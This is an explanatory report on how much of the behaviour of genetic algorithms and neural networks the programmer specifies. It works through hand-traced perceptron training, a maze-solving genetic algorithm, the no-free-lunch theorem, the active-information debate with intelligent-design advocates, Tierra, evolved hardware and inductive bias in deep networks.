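# Genetic algorithms and neural networks as self-modifying systems: how much of their behaviour the programmer specifies

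## What is being asked, and how do the two kinds of system work?

Genetic algorithms and neural networks are two kinds of computer program whose behaviour comes partly from automatic changes made after the programmer has finished writing the code. A genetic algorithm searches for a solution to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, copying the better ones with random changes, and repeating. A neural network is a function built from many simple units, and a training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an artificial neuron with a rule for adjusting its connection strengths, in the late 1950s, and John Holland described the first genetic algorithms in the 1960s.

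In an ordinary program, a person writes every response. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described the procedure as asking a human calculator how the work is done, translating the answer into a table of instructions, and putting the table into the machine. In a payroll program, for example, someone can point to the line of code that produced each figure on a payslip.

It is hard to write explicit rules for recognising handwritten digits. A programmer can start from the idea that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but real handwriting has too many exceptions to any precise version of that rule. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, instead uses a 74-line program that contains no description of any digit. A training run on a large set of labelled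 examples adjusts the network's connection strengths until it recognises digits with more than 96 percent accuracy. Nobody wrote a rule for telling a 9 from a 4, but people did write the program, collect the examples and supply the right answers. The question is how much of the resulting behaviour the programmer specified, and how much came from the run, the data and chance.

Humphrys, a computer scientist, arranges systems on a scale by how much a person leaves to the machine. The scale starts with ordinary programs, then moves to programs that generalise from worked examples, programs that receive only occasional rewards, and genetic algorithms, which receive only an evaluation of each candidate. At the far end are artificial worlds in which a person designs only the laws of physics. The middle of the scale ranks systems by the feedback a person supplies, but the programmer also fixes much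 else.

### The genetic algorithm's loop

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to travel from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. The programmer first chooses an encoding, the format for candidate solutions, which determines which solutions the algorithm can express. Here two binary digits stand for one move (00 is backward, 01 left, 10 forward, 11 right), so each candidate is a string of 200 digits. The programmer also writes a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate. The robot follows the string, and the score is higher the closer it finishes to the exit.

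1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Score every string with the fitness function.
3. Select two parents at random, giving better odds to strings with higher scores. The same string can become a parent more than once.
4. With some set probability, apply crossover: cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails. The strings 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third digit, give 10011111 and 11100100. If no crossover happens, the offspring are plain copies.
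5. Apply mutation: flip each digit of the offspring with a very small probability, such as one in a thousand.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the offspring are as numerous as the old population, replace the old population with them, and return to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is a generation, and Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more. By the end, the population often contains one or more high-scoring strings. The user keeps the best one, in this case a list of moves, and can discard the rest. Steps 3 to 5 contain nothing specific to robots or exits, so the same steps would search for a circuit layout if given a different encoding and fitness function.

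Almost every step involves random choices made with a random-number generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. Runs with different seeds generally differ in detail, so researchers often report averages over many runs.

The scores can come from a person instead of code. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that fills the screen with twenty images, each generated by a small formula. A person clicks on one or two that look interesting, and the program mutates or crosses their formulas to make the next screenful.

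### The neural network's loop

Each unit in a neural network does a short calculation. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together, and adds one further number called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then turns the total z into an output. A perceptron outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Many later networks instead use a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The network's adjustable numbers are its weights (a term that usually includes the biases), which store what it has learned.

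Training needs a set of examples with right answers and an objective, the quantity that training is set up to increase or reduce. When the aim is to reduce it, as with a measure of error, practitioners call it the loss. The loop goes like this:

1. Give the weights starting values, often small random numbers.
2. Feed in an example and compute the weighted sums, layer by layer, up to the output.
3. Compare the output with the right answer to get the error.
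4. Change each weight slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss.
5. Repeat with further examples until the error is low enough or the time runs out.

Step 4 depends on the smooth curve. In a network of perceptrons, a tiny change to one weight can flip a unit from 0 to 1 and upset everything downstream. With sigmoid units a small change in the weights produces a small change in the output, which calculus approximates as

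Δoutput ≈ Σⱼ (∂output/∂wⱼ) Δwⱼ + (∂output/∂b) Δb

Each partial derivative measures how strongly the output responds to one weight, so the training code can calculate whether to raise or lower that weight. A genetic algorithm makes its changes without this kind of information and relies on selection to remove the bad ones.

Training produces a set of weights. The user can then throw away the examples and the training code, but must keep the code that computes the weighted sums, because the weights can't produce an output without it.

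### One neuron, two behaviours

The smallest case fits on a page. *The Perceptron Learning Algorithm*, a textbook chapter with working code, trains a single neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 (it "fires") when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is zero or more. Both weights and the bias start at zero. The code goes through the four possible inputs in a fixed order, 00, 01, 10, 11, and after each one it applies the rule

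w ← w + η(y − ŷ)x and b ← b + η(y − ŷ)

where y is the right answer, ŷ is the neuron's output, and η, the learning rate, is the size of the step, here 1. If the output is right, y − ŷ is zero and nothing changes. If the neuron should have fired and did not, the rule adds 1 to the bias and to the weight of each input that was on. If the neuron fired wrongly, the rule subtracts 1 from the same numbers. These are whole-unit corrections, with no calculus, because a threshold neuron has no slope to follow. The code stops after a complete pass without a mistake.

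The same code runs once with the truth table for AND, where the right answer is 1 only for the input 11, and once with the table for OR, where it is 1 for every input except 00. The runs differ only in the right answers for two of the four inputs, 01 and 10. Every correction appears below, with the input that prompted it and the resulting values of w₁, w₂ and b.

| Correction | AND: input | AND: w₁, w₂, b | OR: input | OR: w₁, w₂, b |
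|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0, 0, 0 | | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 00 | 0, 0, −1 | 00 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1, 1, 0 | 01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 00 | 1, 1, −1 | 00 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 4 | 01 | 1, 0, −2 | 10 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 2, 1, −1 | 00 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 6 | 01 | 2, 0, −2 | | |
| 7 | 10 | 1, 0, −3 | | |
| 8 | 11 | 2, 1, −2 | | |
| 9 | 10 | 1, 1, −3 | | |
| 10 | 11 | 2, 2, −2 | | |
| 11 | 01 | 2, 1, −3 | | |

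Both runs open with the same correction, since both tables give 0 for the input 00 and a neuron with a total of zero fires. They part at the very next input, 01. The total there is −1 and the neuron outputs 0, which is right for AND and wrong for OR. From that point the weights go separate ways. The OR run gets through a clean pass on its fourth attempt and the AND run on its sixth, leaving two neurons that behave differently:

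| Input | AND-trained: total | AND-trained: output | OR-trained: total | OR-trained: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 01 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND neuron's total for the input 11 is exactly zero, which is just enough for it to fire. Neural Networks and Deep Learning uses a slightly different convention, in which a perceptron fires only when the total is above zero. Under that convention, a neuron with the same weights would not fire for any of the four inputs. The neuron's behaviour therefore depends on both its weights and a line of code that a person wrote.

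### Determined, specified, foreseen

Arguments about whether a machine's behaviour was "programmed" often treat three questions as one. The first is whether the behaviour was determined, meaning that the program, data, random seed and hardware together fixed it. The second is whether it was specified, meaning that a person wrote it down or deliberately chose it. The third is whether it was foreseen, meaning that a person knew what it would be before it appeared in the run.

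The AND neuron's behaviour was determined throughout. The run involves no random choices, so it needs no seed, and anyone who repeats it will get 2, 1 and −3.

A person specified the trained neuron's answers but not its weights. The four answers it reproduces were written into the AND table, which is part of the data and not the code. Weights can also be chosen by hand. For the gate called NAND, the reverse of AND, Neural Networks and Deep Learning sets them by hand at −2 and −2, with a bias of 3. The training code, given the NAND table, ends at weights of −2 and −1, with a bias of 2. Both neurons give the right four answers.

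This distinction starts to matter when the inputs are not in the table. AND treats its two inputs alike, but the trained weights are 2 and 1 because of the order of the examples. If 10 comes before 01, the same code ends with 1 and 2. When the trained neuron receives 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, the total is 1 and it fires. If the two inputs are swapped, the total is −1 and it does not fire. The program and the data completely determined that response, but no one specified it, since whoever typed the rows in that order was hardly trying to make the neuron favour its first input.

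A programmer can also specify something that makes no difference to the system's behaviour. For example, they must choose a learning rate, but for a threshold neuron whose weights start at zero, the rate only scales all the final weights by the same factor, so the outputs stay the same.

How much a person can foresee depends on what they know and how much work they are willing to do. *Numerical walkthrough*, a set of teaching notes, tabulates the AND arithmetic step by step for the first two passes and arrives at 2, 1 and −1, the same values as in the fifth correction above. All six passes take only 24 such steps, so a patient person could work out the final weights in advance. There is also a theorem that if a straight line can separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, the rule is certain to reach a correct answer after finitely many corrections. Someone who knows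 this theorem can predict how the trained neuron will answer the four inputs without knowing its final weights.

The XOR table, where the right answer is 1 when exactly one input is on, shows that people can predict behaviour that nobody specified. No straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, so no set of weights lets the neuron get all four answers right. After 100 passes, the code in *The Perceptron Learning Algorithm* still gets two of them wrong. Anyone who knows the geometry can predict that the neuron will fail to match the table, even though the programmer specified the table as its target.

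Programs that don't learn can also be hard to predict. Turing wrote all the rules of a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. Boden says more generally that deterministic processes are not always predictable, since the only way to find out what some of them will do is to run them. Training adds another obstacle. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which is hard to reconcile with Ada Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

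### What "automatic" means

Turing describes a human calculator who follows fixed rules from a book and has no authority to depart from them. Similarly, this report calls a system "automatic" if it runs without human intervention on rules supplied from outside. The AND run fits this description fairly well, since the programmer supplied the correction rule and nobody intervened between the start and the sixth pass. The run itself produced the numbers 2, 1 and −3, which now govern the neuron's output.

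An automatic system is not necessarily autonomous. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in *autonomous systems*, a page from the Bavarian research institute bidt, calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. The neuron can do neither. Boden treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when more of its behaviour comes from mechanisms it formed itself, and by that measure the neuron has a very small amount.

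Some people deny that learning systems are fully automatic because the systems form their own rules during the run, so the rules supplied from outside no longer fully explain their behaviour. Others deny it because people still do part of the work, such as labelling examples or choosing which candidates survive.

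## What does the programmer of a genetic algorithm decide, and what does the run decide?

Before a genetic algorithm starts, its programmer chooses an encoding, a fitness function, the operators that turn old candidates into new ones, a population size and a rule for stopping. A robot in a maze small enough to work through on paper can illustrate how much each choice settles. The maze has ten junctions in a row, and at each one the robot turns left or right. One way is a dead end, and the other leads to the next junction or, at the tenth, to the exit.

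| Choice | In the maze | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Ten letters, each L or R | Routes with an eleventh turn, a pause or a step back |
| Fitness function | The number of junctions the robot passes before it hits a dead end | Any preference between two routes that fail at the same junction |
| Operators | Crossover at one point, and mutation that flips a turn | Other kinds of change, such as moving a block of turns to an earlier place |
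| Population size | Four routes | Comparing more than four routes in a generation |
| Stopping rule | Stop at a score of 10, or after 50 generations | Anything the run would have found later |

The encoding limits what the run can add. Ten letters with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and the run can only pick one of them. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely routes takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. The run therefore contributes at most 10 bits, and less if several routes lead out (8 bits if there are four). For Mitchell's robot, which has 100 moves of two binary digits each to get from entrance to exit, the limit is 200 bits. The programmer supplies the rest of the answer, including its form as a list of turns.

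The effect of the operators depends on the population size. Without mutation, crossover can only give a position a letter that some candidate already has there. If all four starting routes turn the wrong way at the sixth junction, crossover alone will never correct the mistake. About 48 percent of runs that start with four random routes have at least one junction like this, compared with roughly one in 100,000 runs that start with twenty.

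A good fitness function can be very hard to write. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, describe how Zaera, Cliff and Bruten failed to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools, apparently because they could not write a function that captured what schooling is. The three concluded that writing such a function can be at least as difficult as designing the fish's controller by hand.

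### One generation by hand

Suppose the correct route is LRRLR LLRLR (the gap is only there for readability). The program does not contain this string. It contains a model of the maze, walks each candidate through the model, and counts the junctions passed. The run starts with four random routes:

| Route | Turns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | LRLLR LRRLL | 2 |
| B | LRRLL RLRLR | 4 |
| C | RRRLR LLLRR | 0 |
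| D | LLRLR LLRRR | 1 |

If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, B has a 4 in 7 chance at each draw, A 2 in 7, D 1 in 7 and C none. Suppose the random-number generator picks B and D as the first pair, with a cut after the fourth turn, and then B and A, with a cut after the sixth. Suppose it also flips the letter for the fifth turn of the third offspring.

| Offspring | Turns | Score |
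|---|---|---|
| Start of B, end of D | LRRLR LLRRR | 8 |
| Start of D, end of B | LLRLL RLRLR | 1 |
| Start of B, end of A, fifth turn flipped | LRRLR RRRLL | 5 |
| Start of A, end of B | LRLLR LLRLR | 2 |

The average score has risen from 1.75 to 4, and the best from 4 to 8. These are lucky draws, and most seeds would give slower progress. The route that scores 8, which nobody specified, came from the programmer's rules, the layout of the maze and a few random numbers.

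Route D had eight correct turns out of ten, as many as B, but it scored only 1 because one of its mistakes came at the second junction. Its good ending survived by luck. The last of the offspring is a single flip away from the exit, just like the route that scores 8, but with a score of 2 it could easily leave no descendants. A programmer who counted correct turns instead of junctions passed would have favoured different parents, but would need to know the route already to count them.

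### When the candidates are programs

In genetic programming, a variant that the computer scientist John Koza developed, the candidates are whole computer programs of varying size and shape. Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1997) lists five things the user must still decide: the terminals (the inputs a program can use), the functions that can combine them, the fitness measure, the parameters of the run, such as population size, and the rule for ending the run and choosing its result.

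Crossover swaps pieces of program. Koza's example starts with these two parents:

0.234Z + X − 0.789 and ZY × (Y + 0.314Z)

If the cut falls on 0.234Z in one parent and on the bracket in the other, the offspring are

(Y + 0.314Z) + X − 0.789 and ZY × 0.234Z

Both are valid programs, because each swapped piece is a complete expression. For this to work every time, every function must accept any value that another function may return. This is why the user typically supplies a "protected" division, which returns an arbitrary value, such as zero, when a program divides by zero.

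The set of possibilities is far larger than in the maze. With the four arithmetic operations and the terminals X, Y and Z, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ expressions containing exactly ten operations, even without numerical constants. Specifying one of them takes about 51 bits, although many compute the same thing. The run can also determine things that the maze's programmer fixed in advance, such as the length of the answer. In some versions it also determines how many subroutines a program has and how many inputs each one takes. Koza argues that fixing the size and shape beforehand might rule out the solution.

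The user still chooses the ingredients, though. If a fourth quantity matters but is not among the terminals, breeding cannot add it. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, add that the ingredients affect which programs evolution is likely to reach, as well as which ones are possible. High-level building blocks favour some paths over others and bring in the designer's prejudices, so they preferred to evolve networks of simple units, the lowest level they could use, and to let the length of the encoding vary.

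### The no-free-lunch theorem

Breeding from good candidates is not always better than guessing. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In symbols,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two algorithms, m is the number of different candidates each has tried, and d is the list of scores it has found. The sum runs over every function f that could assign scores to the candidates, and each function counts equally. The candidates and the possible scores must be finite in number. Repeated tries of the same candidate do not count, and the measure of performance can depend only on the scores found, not on computing time.

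In *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems* (2009), the mathematician Ronald Meester takes three candidates, a, b and c, each with a score of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible scoring functions. The aim is to find a 1 in at most two looks. Looking at a and then b fails only when both score 0, which is true of two of the eight functions, so the average success rate is 3/4. Looking at two candidates chosen at random succeeds with probability 2/3 on each of the three functions with a single 1, always succeeds on the four with more, and never succeeds on the one with none. The average is (2 + 4)/8, which is also 3/4.

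Häggström (2006), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, compares the no-free-lunch theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because the cards already turned over give no clue to where the ace is. The theorem also holds for narrower averages than the one over all functions, such as the average over every way of assigning one fixed set of scores to the candidates.

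In the maze, a score of 4 for LRRLL RLRLR is a great help in finding a better route, because every route that begins LRRL scores at least 4. It would be no help if someone had assigned the same scores to the routes at random, with 512 routes scoring 0, 256 scoring 1, and so on up to the single route that scores 10. The theorem therefore does not prevent a genetic algorithm from beating guesswork in this maze, but it does imply that the same algorithm must do worse than guesswork on some other problems.

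Success therefore depends on a match between the algorithm and the problem. Wolpert and Macready warn that the existence of some structure in a problem is not enough reason to choose a particular algorithm. Practitioners have to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm, or else rely on a fortunate match. This advice concerns when a person is justified in expecting success, but the theorem leaves open whether a match came from the programmer's knowledge, from luck or from regularities in the world that suit many algorithms.

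### Does the programmer put the answer in?

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of an intelligent cause), and the engineer Robert Marks argue that the match comes from the programmer. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, propose a way to measure it. If p is the probability that a blind search succeeds and q is the probability that the actual search succeeds, they define the "active information" as

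I₊ = −log₂(p/q) = log₂(q/p)

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, and eight tries to open it. Blind search succeeds with probability 8/100,000, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. Someone told that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, which reduces the difficulty to 8.6 bits. The tip therefore contributes 5 bits, and a false tip would contribute a negative number of bits.

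They apply the measure to the Weasel program, which the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986 to show how cumulative selection differs from pure chance. The program starts from random letters, copies them with occasional errors, keeps whichever copy is closest to the line "Methinks it is like a weasel", and repeats. Dembski and Marks analyse a version that also locks each letter in place once it is right, which Dawkins's description does not include. With an alphabet of 27 characters (the letters and a space) and a phrase of 28 characters, their formula for the chance of success within Q tries is

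q = (1 − (1 − 1/27)^Q)²⁸

For 100 tries, this gives a probability of success of about 52 percent, compared with about 8 × 10⁻³⁹ for 100 random guesses at the whole phrase. The active information is about 126 bits. Dembski and Marks are right about its source in this case, because the target line is in the program and the fitness function compares every candidate with it. The programmer specified every letter of the result, and the run determines only the order in which the letters are found. The same is true of Dawkins's version, which does not lock correct letters in place.

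Most fitness functions are different, and the maze can serve as a test. Take a very simple search that starts with a random route, flips one randomly chosen turn, and keeps the new route unless it scores worse. How long it takes depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Must the programmer know the route? | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each turn that matches a stored copy of the route | Yes | 22 |
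| A point for each junction passed | No | 50 |
| A point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise | No | About 512 at best |

Under the junction-counting rule, the only flip that helps is the one at the junction where the robot goes wrong. That is one flip in ten, so each correction takes ten tries on average. About five of the ten turns need correcting, which makes about 50 tries. If the only reward is for reaching the exit, every wrong route scores the same. The best method is then to try the routes one by one without repeats, which takes about 512 tries on average if the exit could lie at the end of any route.

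Counting junctions gives a score that rises gradually, as in the Weasel program, but the fitness function doesn't contain the solution. This search finds the exit within 50 flips in about 56 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for 50 blind guesses, a gain of about 3.5 bits of active information. The programmer deserves some of the credit, having chosen to reward partial progress and to write the turns in the order the robot takes them, but did not know the route. Rewarding partial progress helps only because a robot that gets the early turns right gets further, which is a fact about mazes. Active information therefore measures how well a search fits a problem, but doesn't identify who or what supplied the fit.

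The measure also depends on the baseline. Compared with a single random guess, a computer that tries all 1,024 routes scores the full 10 bits, although nobody has told it anything about the maze. Dembski and Marks accept that repeated guesses add active information in this way. This added information disappears if both searches get the same number of tries, as in their lock example.

Häggström had already answered an earlier form of the argument, in which Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorem against Darwinian evolution. The theorem would apply if the fitness of one DNA sequence did not help predict the fitness of its neighbours. Then changing a single letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. In reality, the animal would probably still be healthy. Häggström sees no need for a designer to explain this, since similar causes tend to have similar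 effects throughout nature. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes a proponent of design who accepts that a landscape smoother than chance would supply some active information, but doubts that it would be enough to account for biology and admits having no proof.

Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, dispute Dembski's related claim that genetic algorithms cannot generate a quantity he calls complex specified information. They find that he uses the term inconsistently and usually rules out only one chance hypothesis, typically that all outcomes are equally likely. Ruling out uniform chance does not show that a person put the result there. This objection also applies to the maze, where the corridors make some improvements much easier to find than they would be under uniform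 chance.

Dembski and Marks argue further in *The Search for a Search* (2010) that if a successful search needs assistance, the assistance must have come from somewhere. Dembski made the case again in January 2026 on the podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, whose notes describe information in a search as redistributed from sources that already existed. That description is reasonable for the maze, but the maze is one of those sources, so the principle does not show that all the information came from the programmer.

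Meester rejects the intelligent-design conclusion but thinks that computer simulations are a special case. Meester's example is an experiment by Lenski and colleagues (2003) with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers gave extra processing time to organisms that could perform certain logical operations, and the organisms evolved complicated operations out of simpler ones, sometimes in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Meester argues that an algorithm can reach such a special target only if the programmers fit the algorithm to it, and concludes that they programmed with insight into the goal.

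Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman, in *Simulation of biological evolution under attack, but not really*, reply that people also design weather simulations with care, yet nobody concludes from this that real weather has a purpose. They add that the no-free-lunch theorem is irrelevant to whether a simulation has a target. Both sides are partly right about how much the programmer specifies. Lenski's team specified which operations would earn a reward but not the programs that earned it, and Meester accepts that careful tailoring leaves room for unanticipated solutions.

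### Results that nobody specified

Active information also needs a target to measure against. Erik (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, notes that Dembski and Marks take the search space and a fixed target as given. But some of the most interesting results in artificial evolution were not set as targets beforehand.

Channon and Damper describe an experiment by Sannier and Goodman (1987) in which simple creatures moved around a grid whose opposite edges joined up. Food grew in two separate farms, and one had summer while the other had winter. A farm also yielded less if the creatures had eaten too much or too little of its food in the previous season. Each creature carried rules for moving in eight directions, depending on whether there was food next to it. It gained strength by eating, lost strength with every time step, reproduced above one strength threshold and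 died below another.

Two ways of life evolved. "Farmers" stayed in one farm, and their numbers rose and fell with the seasons. "Nomads" circled the world, timing their journey to pass through each farm in its summer. When the experimenters tested each group alone, the farmers managed without the nomads, but the nomads needed farmers to keep the farms from falling into neglect between visits. The programmers did not specify either group, but they did write the seasons and the penalty for neglect that made both ways of life advantageous.

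The biologist Tom Ray's system Tierra had no fitness function to score programs on a task. Ray wrote a single program that copied itself, put it into a computer's memory, and added random errors. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest, so programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants. Some of the programs that evolved were just over a quarter of the original's length. Others were parasites, which had lost almost half of their code, including the part that does the copying, and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Hosts then evolved immunity to the parasites, and some of these hosts made parasites copy the host.

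Channon and Damper worked out how many mutations evolution needed to produce parasites in Tierra. Programs in Tierra find pieces of code by searching the memory for a four-bit label. The label of the copying routine was 1100, and the label at the end of the program was 1110. Flipping one bit turns the first label into the second. The program then measures itself as ending before the copying routine, so its offspring lack the routine. These offspring are parasites, because their search for the missing label leads them to a neighbour's copying routine. One more flip, in a different label, produces a host that is immune to them. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, similarly concludes that parasites appeared because Ray's design made them very easy for evolution to find.

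This makes the parasites less impressive as inventions, but Ray still did not specify them. He chose the labels so that mutated programs would still run, and changing one bit happened to produce a parasite. A programmer's choices can make a result likely even if the programmer did not choose that result or notice that it was possible.

Something similar can happen with an ordinary fitness function. Cliff and colleagues evolved the control networks of simulated robots that had touch sensors and very low-resolution vision. The evaluation function did not explicitly require a robot to use its vision, but the run produced robots that steered by sight, using the visual sensors the experimenters had provided. Channon and Damper hold that a fitness function "can only select for that which is specified". That is true of the score, but these robots show that the programmer need not specify how a candidate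 achieves it.

### Evolution in hardware

All of these systems were software, so a candidate could respond only to what a person had specified in advance. A simulated robot cannot learn to follow a draught towards the exit of its maze if nobody has simulated the air. Physical devices can respond to things nobody specified. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each candidate by how well the real chip told two tones apart. The resulting circuit relied on physical effects in the silicon that a digital description of the chip leaves out. Later, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, and obtained one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers and used those instead of generating its own.

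The theorist Peter Cariani asked how a designer could build a device that outperforms the designer's own specifications. He argues that evolution in pure software recombines the basic elements its author supplied, while evolution in physical material can form a new sensor and so bring in a kind of input that nobody provided. Taylor uses a similar test for real novelty, which is whether evolving individuals can come to sense new aspects of their surroundings, for example by starting to use sound or light. Taylor suspects that most software systems produce only more of the same.

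Channon and Damper think a solution that exploits unknown physical properties reveals the observer's ignorance of the device, and that evolution has not created anything new. The silicon did have those properties all along, but a circuit that responds to radio waves behaves differently from one that does not, and in Bird and Layzell's experiment selection turned an irrelevant property of the hardware into an input. The experimenters still wrote the fitness function, which rewarded the radio because it measured only the output signal.

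## What does the designer of a neural network decide, and what does training decide?

The designer of a neural network chooses an architecture (the units and the connections between them), an objective, the training data, an optimiser (the rule for changing the weights in response to errors), the starting weights and the length of training. Two of these have rough counterparts in a genetic algorithm. The architecture is like the encoding, because it limits what the weights can express, and the objective is like the fitness function. The single neuron that learned AND is small enough to show the effect of every choice.

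| Choice | How it reaches behaviour | In the AND neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Limits the responses that any weights can produce | One neuron can only separate its inputs with a straight line |
| Objective | Defines an error and how much each kind matters | A wrong 1 and a wrong 0 count the same |
| Data | Supply some right answers and leave the rest open | Two different answers turn AND into OR |
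| Optimiser | Settles on one of many sets of weights that fit the data | The corrections end at 2, 1 and −3, though 1, 1 and −2 also fit |
| Starting weights | Fix where the run begins, and often where it ends | A run that starts at 1, 1 and −2 makes no corrections, and that neuron treats its two inputs alike |
| Training length | Fixes how far the run gets | After two passes instead of six, the neuron gives the answers for OR |

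Each row includes smaller decisions. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2018) mentions the number of layers, the number of units in each, what the inputs and outputs stand for, and the learning rate, and complains that designers rarely discuss them as assumptions. Designers can also leave a choice to training, as when researchers train the learning rule itself. They can make additional decisions too, as when developers of language models write documents describing the behaviour they want.

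### What an architecture excludes and what it assumes

The single neuron's failure on XOR comes from its architecture, so more examples or a better optimiser would not help. To match the XOR table, it would need

b < 0, w₁ + b ≥ 0, w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, which contradicts the last condition.

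Adding two more neurons removes the limit. Both inputs go to the trained OR neuron (weights 1 and 1, bias −1) and to the trained NAND neuron (weights −2 and −1, bias 2), and the outputs of those two go to the trained AND neuron (weights 2 and 1, bias −3). The AND neuron fires only when at least one input is on but not both, which is XOR. Training found all nine numbers, but a person had to decide to connect three neurons in this way.

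A designer can also build an assumption about the data into the architecture. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across an image. A 3-by-3 grid multiplies the nine pixels under it by its nine weights, adds the results, and moves along by one pixel. It fits into a 28-by-28 image in 26 × 26 positions, so the output is 26 by 26. Not counting biases, this layer has 9 weights, while a fully connected layer between the same input and output has 784 × 676 = 529,984, one for each pair of input and output pixels.

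The convolutional layer is a special case of the fully connected one. It fixes 523,900 of the fully connected layer's weights at zero and makes the other 6,084 share nine values. In effect, the designer has assumed that useful features are small, and that a feature worth detecting in one corner of the picture is worth detecting everywhere. Both assumptions are sensible for photographs but would be poor for a table of medical results, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

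### Why learning from finite data needs a bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another when the data allow both. Suppose we train the OR neuron on only three rows of its table: 0 for the input 00, and 1 for 01 and 10. Those rows fit both OR and XOR, which differ only in the missing answer for 11. Training makes the same five corrections as it did with the full table, because none of them came from the row for 11, so the neuron still fires for that input. It learns OR because no weights give XOR, and that result is wrong if the user wanted XOR.

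The number of possible completions doubles with every missing row. A table with seven on-off inputs has 128 rows. If a network has seen 64 of them, there are 2⁶⁴ ways (about 18 billion billion) to fill in the others, and all of them agree with the data. A learner with no preference among them would do no better than guessing on the missing rows. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples shows that all learners do equally badly on rows they have not seen, averaged over every possible table. A learner that does well on real problems must therefore have a bias that suits them.

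In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, turned this into an objection. He argued that a network generalises "correctly" only because its designers have narrowed the possible generalisations to suit their own sense of what is relevant. For example, a designer who wants OR and uses a single neuron has ruled out the rival answer in advance.

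Modern networks are a harder case for Dreyfus, because their architectures exclude very little. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a network with ten layers and well over 10,000 weights, which could reproduce any of the 2¹²⁸ possible 128-row tables. They trained it on 64 rows of a table until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. For tables with a simple pattern, it did much better than guessing, although its design did not prevent it from filling in the test rows wrongly.

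To find out why, they set the weights at random 100 million times, with no training at all, and recorded the table that each setting produced. They measured a table's complexity, K, by how much its list of answers could be compressed, much as a zip program compresses a file. The probability of getting a particular table f fell roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

The number of tables with complexity K grows as 2^K, which nearly offsets the lower probability that random weights give to each complicated table. A network with random weights is therefore about as likely to produce a simple table as a complicated one, whereas a table chosen uniformly at random is almost certain to be complicated. To a first approximation, training selects among the tables that fit the data in the same proportions as random weights would, which favours simple tables.

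Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simple tables, which makes their case stronger than earlier ones. With a certain kind of unit, a wider spread of starting weights makes complicated tables more likely. At a spread of 8 instead of 1, the simplest tables were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average table, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complicated tables. The altered network still fitted its 64 training rows perfectly, but did significantly worse on the unseen rows of simple tables. Both versions did badly on very complicated tables. Standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs gave a similar pattern, though the researchers could not calculate all the probabilities for them.

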